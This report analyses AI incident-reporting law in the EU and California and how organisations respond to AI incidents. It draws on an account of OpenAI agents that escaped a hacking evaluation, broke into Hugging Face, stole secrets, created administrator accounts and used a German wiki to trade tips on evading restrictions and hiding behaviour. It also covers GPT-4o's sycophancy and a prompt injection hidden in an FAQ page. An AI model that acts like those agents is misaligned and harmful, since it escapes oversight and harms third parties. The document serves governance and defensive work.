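On either argument, the duty to report depends on what the agents happened to damage. Suppose they had escaped in the same way but found the test answers on a public web page. OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been just as bad, but nobody would have suffered serious harm and the law would not have required a report. This supports Bastians and Herbosch's doubts about future incidents.

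One such case may already exist. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv says this suggests OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

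### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, and used it to exchange messages. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that researchers identified more than 15,000 edits. Some of the messages described how to get around restrictions, finish evaluation tasks faster or hide certain behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wikis as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations. The public learned of this only in early September, through Reuters.

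Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the takeover fell below the Act's standard. In his second article he goes through the elements: nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, and he considers that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of that. Hennis writes for a firm that sells AI compliance training, but his argument follows the text of the definition closely and is hard to fault. Wikis usually keep their old versions, so someone could probably undo the 15,000 edits, which would weaken any objection from the wiki's owner that the agents made the site unusable.

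It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the takeover. Hennis and Benin Web TV write that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. The EU policy news outlet Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts refer to the same public remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Someone may have confused this report with the one on Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is somewhat more credible because it is later and rests on further contact with the Commission.

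Hennis has a plausible explanation for why OpenAI might have reported the wiki. The company had just said publicly that the industry should disclose more about unintended behaviour, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. If OpenAI did not report the wiki, the case shows how much a threshold based on harm can leave out. Hennis cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the takeover for weeks before saying anything in public.

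Mission Local reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the wiki either. However, agents that share methods for hiding their behaviour from a developer come fairly close to the law's category of deception, and it doesn't matter for that category that the wiki was dormant. The dispute would again be about whether the messages demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That is hard to show, so the wiki falls outside the Californian test, whereas the European test excludes it because the harm was too small.

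By 24 November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Several systems and many small events

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They give the example of German petrol stations whose pricing programs reacted to each other, so that prices rose without any agreement between the owners. Each program did what its designers wanted. If a provider has to report only after it finds a probable causal link between its own system and a harm, every provider in this example could examine its program, find nothing wrong and report nothing.

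Assuming that an incident is a single occurrence also causes a problem when small harms add up. Suppose a program overcharges 100,000 people by €20 each. The total harm is €2 million, but no single overcharge is serious. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the attack with Claude as a real example, because its effect accumulated over many tasks. They want the guidance to cover harm that builds up over several occurrences, including non-physical harm.

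Not all of their examples help. In the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. The crash illustrates the speed of such interactions well, but a fall in prices that mostly reverses the same day may not be serious harm to property, so a better account of causation would not necessarily make it reportable. In another example, a Russian network planted propaganda that AI models then repeated. That seems to be mainly a problem of contaminated data, which would exist even with only one model.

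The Act is also more flexible than the draft they criticise. A serious incident may result indirectly from a system's behaviour, and Article 3(49) does not require the system to be the only cause. The Commission could therefore address much of the objection without changing the law, by stating that a provider must report when its system probably contributed to a harm. The OECD's definition already refers to one or more systems and to a series of events.

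Such a rule would still be difficult to apply when the systems belong to different companies. The some 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face break-in all belonged to OpenAI, which could examine their records together. A petrol station owner, by contrast, sees only their own prices. A regulator or researcher who can see everyone's prices is more likely to notice the pattern, so outsiders need a way to report it.

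### Who can report from outside

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. The AI Office has since opened three channels, according to Help Net Security. Individuals and organisations can file complaints about AI systems within the AI Office's remit, though not anonymously. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about the model's provider.

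None of these channels suits the researchers who found the German wiki very well. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models under Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to report serious incidents. The other two channels were not meant for the researchers unless they worked with OpenAI or built on its models. They could write to the AI Office, but without a formal procedure to rely on.

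California's portal is more open because the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) invites members of the public, as well as developers, to submit critical safety incidents confidentially. But outsiders can only report incidents they know about, and most of what agents do inside a company leaves no public trace. KQED notes that SB 53 reports go to the state, not the public, so one company's report does not automatically warn anyone else.

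### Proposals for a lower threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public knows about a risk. These would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures, even if nobody is harmed. Arnold and Llerena would also extend the laws to models that a company uses only internally, which are often more capable than its public products and may run with fewer safeguards, as in the evaluation that led to the break-in. Since today's state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, they argue that a wider duty to report would place little burden on companies.

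GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, similarly recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests trial arrangements that would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Such protection matters more when less serious incidents must be reported, because a company can often keep a near miss secret but can rarely hide a death.

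The main difficulty with near misses is their number. At ChatGPT's scale, even one near miss per million answers would mean thousands of reports a day, and no regulator could read them all. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports. These would work for familiar failures, but rare and unfamiliar events, such as an agent escaping from a closed environment, would still need separate reports.

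A lower threshold can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments uncover, but no law requires thorough assessments, the easiest response is to do fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want minimum requirements for the assessments. For urgent cases, they propose a short first notice and a full report once the company has dealt with the danger, much as Article 73 already allows.

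On 18 November 2026 California published its own proposals. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations to expand incident reporting and to require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The announcement does not define the new reporting threshold, so it is unclear whether the state would have received a report about Hugging Face or the German wiki. Until California changes the law, the threshold in SB 53 still applies.

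### Incidents that cross borders

Both test cases crossed a border or could easily have done so. An American company's agents took over a German site, and Hugging Face has users in many countries. European law has some rules for escalating such cases. A national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident reported under Article 73, whether or not the authority has acted on it. If a breach harms people in several member states, the provider has two days to report it instead of 15.

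The EU and other countries have no comparable automatic step. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement. They want the United States and its close allies to share selected information in this way. Within the United States, some state laws restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, although these assessments may contain the first signs of a threat to national security.

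An agreement would need criteria for which incidents to pass on. The amount of harm is an unreliable criterion for the same reasons as within one country, and it would also be slow, since governments often need weeks to establish it. More useful criteria would be whether the harm is continuing, whether it can spread to systems abroad, and whether other countries run the same model or software. A previously unknown security flaw in widely used software would meet the last criterion on the day it was discovered. The San Francisco power cut stopped hundreds of cars but would meet none of the three, because no car abroad depended on the same operators.

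## How an organisation responds to an AI incident

When an incident begins, a company usually has far less information than a regulator will later ask for, perhaps only a strange log entry or a handful of complaints. Computer security teams have a procedure for this situation, which they developed for break-ins. They prepare, notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, stop the damage, save the evidence, restore the service and tell the people affected. Learned models complicate every step, because their failures can come and go, there is often no attacker, and the faulty part may belong to a supplier.

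The standard American guide to incident response is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies to any computer system and sorts the work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Three other guides adapt this kind of practice to AI. The most detailed is *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is for managers, response teams and policymakers. The third is a 2024 guidebook from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for American intelligence agencies. Brennen (2026) summarises its advice in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*.

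| Guide | Scope | Most useful part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61 revision 3 | Any computer system | Terms that security teams already use | Not tailored to AI |
| Coalition for Secure AI | AI systems, from preparation to review | Lists of what to log and how to contain each type of system | All six sample playbooks concern attacks |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Mainly the emergency phases, from detection to recovery | A check of whether staff can observe and control each component | By its own account, not a list of best practices |
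| In-Q-Tel, in Brennen's summary | AI failures with or without an attacker | A containment plan for every system before release | Names policy topics without giving the steps |

An organisation could reasonably start from the NIST guide, since its security staff probably already know it, and take the technical detail from the Coalition. It would still have to write its own instructions for accidental failures.

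### Incidents without an attacker

A 2021 analysis cited by Brennen found that 95% of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, which leaves eight or nine with an attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks, which each give step-by-step instructions for one type of incident, cover only attacks. They deal with poisoned training data, hostile instructions in prompts, tampering with an agent's memory or documents, and stolen cloud credentials. The Coalition also tells organisations to keep playbooks for bias and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as inputs change, but it provides no sample of either. A hospital whose scan model begins to miss bleeds after a change of scanner would have to write its own playbook.

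The 95% figure, however, comes from a count that ends before the release of ChatGPT, and hostile instructions have become much easier to deliver now that many systems accept ordinary text. The count also includes only incidents the media reported, so it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it gives trivial and deadly incidents equal weight. The share of attacks today could be considerably higher, but it would have to rise tenfold to reach half of all incidents.

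The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a breach for one company and a malfunction for the other, so it does not fit either category well. If playbooks are organised by cause, responders have to find the cause before they can choose a playbook. Organising them by symptom, such as "an agent has reached a system outside its task", would be more practical, because the first measures are the same whoever or whatever is responsible.

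### Inventory and suppliers

Preparation starts with an inventory of the models in use. It should record each model's version and owner, the data and prompts the model depends on, the tools it is allowed to use, and the supplier of each part. Without this inventory, a company may not know that a faulty model is running in one of its products.

The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates the problem with an invented supply chain. Company D supplies a model, and Company E retrains it for Company F on data with wrong labels. F's production plans then go wrong. Neither D nor E has kept retraining logs, so nobody finds the cause, and F ends the contract. In the institute's alternative ending, an auditing AI catches the wrong labels and corrects the model automatically. This ending is a vision, not a test result. The simpler part of the remedy is that E should give F a record of the training data,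 which needs no new technology.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a similar scenario in which an electricity grid operator relies on a vendor's AI assistant. The assistant recommends an unsafe action, and recovery is slow partly because it is unclear what the vendor and the operator are each responsible for.

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that providers look after the model, its safety training and the servers it runs on, while organisations that use the model control its prompts, filter its inputs and outputs, and detect incidents. The customer would then detect incidents but depend on the provider for many of the corrections, so the contract needs to state whom the customer can call at night, how soon the provider must answer and which records it must hand over.

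### Who may switch the system off

Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. In the Coalition's sample allocation of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff are consulted. Consulting lawyers is sensible before a planned withdrawal, but in the middle of the night it could delay an urgent shutdown by hours. A safer rule would let the person on call stop the system first and consult the lawyers afterwards.

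According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers that follow the Code must also allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This makes it clear which managers are accountable for a risk over the long term, but does not by itself establish whether an engineer may stop a training run immediately.

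Few developers have published clear rules for responding to AI incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was the escalation procedure, meaning who must be told about a problem and what they must then do.

| Company | Score for escalation procedures |
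|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% |
| Anthropic, G42, xAI | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere | 10% or less |

NVIDIA scored highest because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. xAI describes its responses in more detail than most, but reserves discretion at every step. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to develop or release a model. The frameworks are therefore much clearer about planned decisions than about emergencies.

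Stelling and colleagues note that they rated documents rather than practice, and checked whether commitments exist more than how good they are. A company with a poor score may have a good internal plan that it has not published. Companies that score well may also respond poorly in practice. OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety before the Hugging Face incident, but its staff still failed to pass on early warnings.

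Exercises show whether a plan works. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented scenario every quarter, along with practical drills in reading logs and containing a fault. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The scenario is a good one because there is no attacker to block, and switching the tool off would leave the officials without its help in judging the video.

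Such preparation is fairly cheap. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked frameworks and playbooks for incident response third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness, although they did not place them in the top ten for importance. The paper draws on only a little over 20 leaders and experts, and some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

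### What to record

For a conventional program, investigators can often repeat the failure by giving the program the same input. This is less reliable with a language model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. The system therefore has to save the original output when it occurs. The Coalition's list of things to log includes:

- the time, the session and the identity of the user or program
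- the full prompt, including the developer's standing instructions, and the full output
- the name and version of the model
- the documents the system retrieved
- the agent's calls to outside tools

It is easy to forget to preserve the documents a model retrieved. In another of the Japanese institute's invented cases, someone hides an instruction in a call centre's list of frequently asked questions, and the model starts telling customers that all returns are free. If someone later corrects the page without keeping the old version, the investigator cannot see what caused the answer. A record of the agent's permissions at the time of the incident matters for the same reason. If staff narrow them afterwards, the current settings no longer show what the agent could do.

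Text logs are cheap to store, since a million exchanges a day at 10 kilobytes each come to only 10 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping them, because prompts can contain medical details, passwords or business secrets, and a large archive of them is a target for thieves. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to decide, when they design a system, how long to keep its data. Deleting logs sooner reduces the privacy risk, but a company that deletes them after 30 days cannot reconstruct an incident that began 60 days before anyone noticed it.

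### Detection and triage

A conventional program that fails often crashes or returns an error message, but a model that fails usually returns an answer in the normal form, so the service appears to be working. Staff therefore rely on complaints as well as automatic monitors, and complaints are informative only in large numbers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 normally leads to a complaint, and a fault doubles that rate. A company that gives 10,000 answers a day will see complaints rise from about one a day to two, which ordinary fluctuation could hide for a week or more. At a million answers a day, complaints rise from about 100 to 200, which is obvious by the first evening. The supplier of a model can therefore detect some faults long before any of its customers can, provided that customers pass on the complaints they receive.

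Triage means deciding how serious an incident is and how urgently to respond. The Coalition's criteria are severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on customers or patients. For a learned model, responders also need to know how often the fault occurs, which they can hardly judge from a single bad output. Trying the same input again can easily miss the fault. If it appears in 5% of runs, ten attempts have a 60% chance of showing nothing, so a support worker who closes a complaint because she "could not reproduce it" may be closing a real one. Searching the logs for similar inputs is usually a better test because it covers many more runs.

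Some faults are urgent even if they have happened only once. An agent that has obtained a password it should not have can do more damage every minute, whereas a model that gets dates wrong will do about as much harm tomorrow as today. Responders should consider what the system could do next as well as what it has done.

### Filter, narrower permissions, rollback or shutdown

It can take weeks to understand why a complicated AI system failed, so In-Q-Tel recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan states what to do with the system during those weeks. The table compares four common measures, and its times are rough estimates.

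| Measure | Time to take effect | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Minutes to hours | Some legitimate requests | People or agents phrase things differently |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes to hours | Tasks that need the tool or data | The harm comes from the model's words alone |
| Rollback | Hours to days | Improvements since the old version | The old version has the same fault, or the cause lies in the data |
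| Shutdown | Minutes, if a switch exists | The whole service | People depend on the service, or other copies keep running |

An example shows why it often makes sense to combine them. A chatbot gives 100,000 answers an hour, of which 100 are harmful. A filter takes one hour to install and blocks 80% of the harmful answers, and a rollback takes 24 hours and removes the fault completely. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores legitimate answers that the filter blocks.)

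| Response | Harmful answers in 48 hours | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1,040 | 0 |
| Rollback only | 2,400 | 0 |
| Filter, then rollback | 560 | 0 |
| Shutdown after six minutes, until the rollback is complete | 10 | 2.39 million |

Compared with the filter and rollback, the shutdown prevents another 550 harmful answers but withholds 2.39 million answers from users. The shutdown is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about 4,300 times as bad as a missing one. That is likely if the chatbot recommends fatal doses of medicine, but not if it gets football scores wrong.

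OpenAI combined a quick measure with a slower one when a model update went wrong in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers felt something was slightly off. By 27 April the company had seen enough feedback to conclude the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On 28 April it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

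The episode lasted about four days. Each flattering answer would have looked unremarkable on its own. OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the old version and knew that the problem had begun with the update. The rollback still took a day, even for the company that built the model. A business that rents a model may be unable to roll back if the supplier no longer offers the earlier version. Its remaining options are to filter, narrow the permissions, change supplier or switch the feature off.

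For agents, narrowing permissions is usually the best first step because it works before anyone knows the cause. For example, an agent that cannot send payments will not send a wrong one, even if it misreads its instructions. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends building systems so that staff can isolate one component and keep the rest running. If a chatbot's document search goes wrong, for instance, staff could turn off the search while the chatbot continues to answer.

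Staff can isolate a faulty component if they can both see what each component is doing and stop it, which the institute calls observability and controllability. Staff who can stop the system but not see inside it tend to shut down too much, while those who can see a fault but not stop it can only monitor it. The institute regards a system with neither property as the most dangerous. Checking for both before release is useful because they are hard to add during an emergency.

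In-Q-Tel also asks organisations to decide in advance when to watch an incident instead of stopping it. Security teams sometimes let a human intruder continue for a while to learn what he wants. There is less reason to do this with an organisation's own model, because the team can run a copy in isolation later. The copy may not behave exactly the same way, but it will not harm anyone while the team studies it.

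### Preserving evidence

Containment can destroy evidence. A restart clears the working memory, a rollback replaces the faulty model, and resetting an agent's memory deletes any entries that caused the error. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises teams to copy the evidence before containment, including the model's parameters and the database from which it retrieves documents.

Copying the system before containing it is wrong if people are being harmed in the meantime. Teams can often avoid this conflict by disconnecting the system without deleting anything, then copying it. For instance, removing an agent's network access stops most of what it can do and leaves its files intact. Teams should also record each containment measure and its time. Otherwise an investigator may mistake the responders' changes for part of the incident.

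AI tools can help to search the logs, but the Coalition warns that an attacker can target these tools too, for instance by hiding instructions in the material they read. It recommends running them in isolation. In July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to investigate a breach, but their safety rules blocked tasks related to analysing malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then switched to GLM, a family of openly available models. It now advises others to keep a model of their own ready for investigations, which also avoids sending sensitive evidence to an outside service, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

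### Recovery and notice

After an ordinary break-in, a team removes the intruder, closes the gap, replaces stolen passwords and rebuilds the affected machines. Hugging Face did all of this. If a model was at fault, its developer also has to correct the model or the data and test the correction. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring the service in stages, with closer monitoring and formal approval at each stage. If only 1% of users get the service back at first, a failed correction does less damage, but a rare fault may not show up among so few people.

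When a failure is intermittent, an organisation may not know whom to tell, whereas a company that loses a customer database knows whose records were in it. For example, if a hospital learns that its scan model has missed one bleed in every 500 scans, and the faulty version has read 20,000 scans, about 40 patients are affected, but nobody knows which. The hospital can have doctors recheck all 20,000 scans, or run a corrected model on them and have doctors check only those where the two versions' results differ. The second option takes far less work, but it misses any bleed that both versions miss. Either way, the hospital needs to have kept the scans and a record of which version read each one.

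A company also has to decide whether to warn people before it is sure. An early warning may be wrong or alarm people needlessly, but it lets them protect themselves, for example by changing a password or getting a second opinion. A good compromise seems to be a short first notice that separates what the company knows from what it suspects, followed by dated updates. Legal deadlines often require something similar.

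### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The response to the Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented, mostly by OpenAI itself. The table draws on two OpenAI sources, the technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
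| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test of hacking skills; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised server offline and keeps a copy of its storage |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking skills resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent system |
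| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Detection worked better than the outcome suggests, and the failures were in triage and in passing information on. Staff or monitoring tools detected something wrong on three occasions before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes the technical report as an account of warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

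On 27 June the responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to the test. They also recognised that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Yet the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A plausible explanation is that they expected a test of hacking skills to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert seemed harmless once they had traced it to the test. But tracing an alert to a test does not show that the activity is staying within the test's limits.

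Eight days later the agents' activity had brought the server down. This time OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which is close to what the guides recommend. However, OpenAI writes that the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it in June. They treated the event as a server compromise, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. In the Japanese institute's terms, OpenAI could control the server but did not observe enough of what the agents were doing with it.

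OpenAI concludes that some of the early signs should have led to a response sooner, though such signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and a company that tests hacking skills must get many alerts that reveal no real problem. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on what staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

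This rule reverses the burden of proof. It would have helped in June, because the alert was genuine and nobody could have shown it to be false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report. If an unexplained message board is rated as minor, the same thing could happen again. The rule also depends on false alarms being rare. Staff who have to pause expensive work several times a day will be tempted to lower the severity of the next alert.

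### Containing the agents after 19 July

The events of 19 July show why the limit is 30 minutes rather than a day. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's cloud storage, and later that afternoon they gained control of a machine in one of its research clusters. If responders had been paged at once and had paused the test half an hour later, the pause would have come two hours before the agents stole the secrets.

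Once OpenAI understood the problem, it used almost every kind of containment. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. They blocked the test from running, cut off the agents' outgoing network access and separated the research environment from the package server. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that every job using the model family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had trained the models itself, yet it found this version ten days after the alert, which is a strong argument for keeping an up-to-date inventory.

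OpenAI encrypted the main model and restricted access to it rather than deleting it, so investigators could still study it but researchers could no longer use it. It also stopped work on models derived from the main model, because a model trained from a faulty one may inherit the fault. Each type of work now needs separate clearance before it restarts, unlike on 7 July, when testing resumed two days after the server failed.

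### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. It stated that an autonomous AI system had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners or customers, and promised to contact any who were affected. This was a good early notice because it separated the known facts from the open questions.

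The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the same account. OpenAI knew whom to warn because it had saved this evidence. Without it, the two companies might have gone on investigating the same incident separately.

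OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. In the first update, it disclosed that in the same incident the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of those services. OpenAI moved commendably fast between 20 and 21 July, but for the people affected the delay began earlier. OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face had to work out for itself what was attacking it.

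### The outside investigation

A company investigating its own failure has an interest in the result, so it matters who else can examine the evidence. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

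The main limit of the investigation was the period it covered. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also notes that OpenAI defined this scope. It includes the break-in, but not the warnings in May and June, the repair on 5 July or the response after 19 July. The public therefore has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account to judge how well it handled the incident. This account is credible in that OpenAI admits embarrassing mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell whether it admits all of them.

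The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants future investigations to go further by establishing which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

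## Finding the cause and checking that the correction holds

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace a failure to one line with a wrong condition. Correcting the line makes the failure disappear, and changing it back makes the failure return. A learned model has no such line because training adjusts all its parameters together, so a single failure may have many partial causes spread over the data, the loss and the settings. Investigators may find a change that prevents the failure without learning what produced it, because many other changes might have prevented it too.

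Anthropic could not identify a single root cause after its own models caused cybersecurity incidents. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time, and it suspects, with some evidence, that newer training environments are responsible. But a developer changes many things between models, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

### Four causes of one failure

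Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a failure can have several causes at once. Waymo's recall report of December 2025 describes a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the cars in mid-September. It changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The report's field for the cause of the defect is blank.

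The table separates four kinds of cause in this case. Each suggests a different correction.

| Kind of cause | In the school-bus case | Correction it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering input | A stopped bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm | A rule that the car stays put until the lights go off |
| Gap in data or training | Wrong predictions about what a stopped school bus will do | More recordings of school buses, then retraining |
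| Missing safeguard | One wrong answer from a remote assistant can send the car past a bus | A second check before the car moves |
| Organisational decision | Waymo released the update without noticing the problem, and kept its cars running at school times | A school-bus test before every release, or no trips at those times |

A company that corrects one of these causes may leave the others in place. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo that already had the corrected software passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four other cars passed the bus before the assistant in Michigan answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo. The passing traffic may have made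 the wrong answer seem plausible, though the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The mechanism in the recall report may not cover all the other violations either. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that it does not match the videos, many of which show the car neither visibly stopping nor even slowing down. One car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, but Austin's school district alone had documented at least 19 violations by the time of the recall. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 onwards. If any of those came before the August release, that release cannot be the whole explanation. Leaving too early and never stopping probably result from different faults, so correcting the first fault would not correct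 the second.

### Reproducing an intermittent failure

To test an explanation, investigators need to make the failure happen again. They use the logs to restore everything the system had at the time, then run the same case many times. By the rule of three, they need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

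Next, the investigators change one thing at a time and compare failure rates. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly promises free returns in 20 of 400 runs, but in only 1 of 400 after they remove one page from the documents it retrieves. The page clearly contributes to the error. A single correct run without the page would have shown almost nothing, because 95% of the runs with the page were also correct.

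Restarting from a state saved shortly before the failure helps when an agent works in many steps. If an agent takes a wrong turn in one run in 100, and then deletes a file in one in ten of those runs, the deletion occurs in only one full run in 1,000, but in one in ten runs that start just after the wrong turn. Investigators can then study the deletion with far fewer runs, but they still have to find out separately why the agent took the wrong turn.

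Engineers can test a car's new software by replaying the recorded sensor data. This works until the new software does something different from the old. After that, the recorded traffic no longer reacts to the car, so a simulator has to generate the other drivers' behavior.

If the failure does not return, that may only be because the investigators have not restored a condition it depends on, such as a heavily loaded server, or because a supplier has changed the model without changing its name.

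### What each correction can break

A rule for the reported input is quick to write and readable. Waymo's correction of November 2025 resembles such a rule. The software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying put for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. This works only if the car recognises the bus and its signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December Waymo reviewed recordings of "various light patterns and conditions" with the Austin district, which suggests that recognition was also in doubt. Rules for chatbots have the same weakness, since a filter that blocks one harmful sentence lets a paraphrase through.

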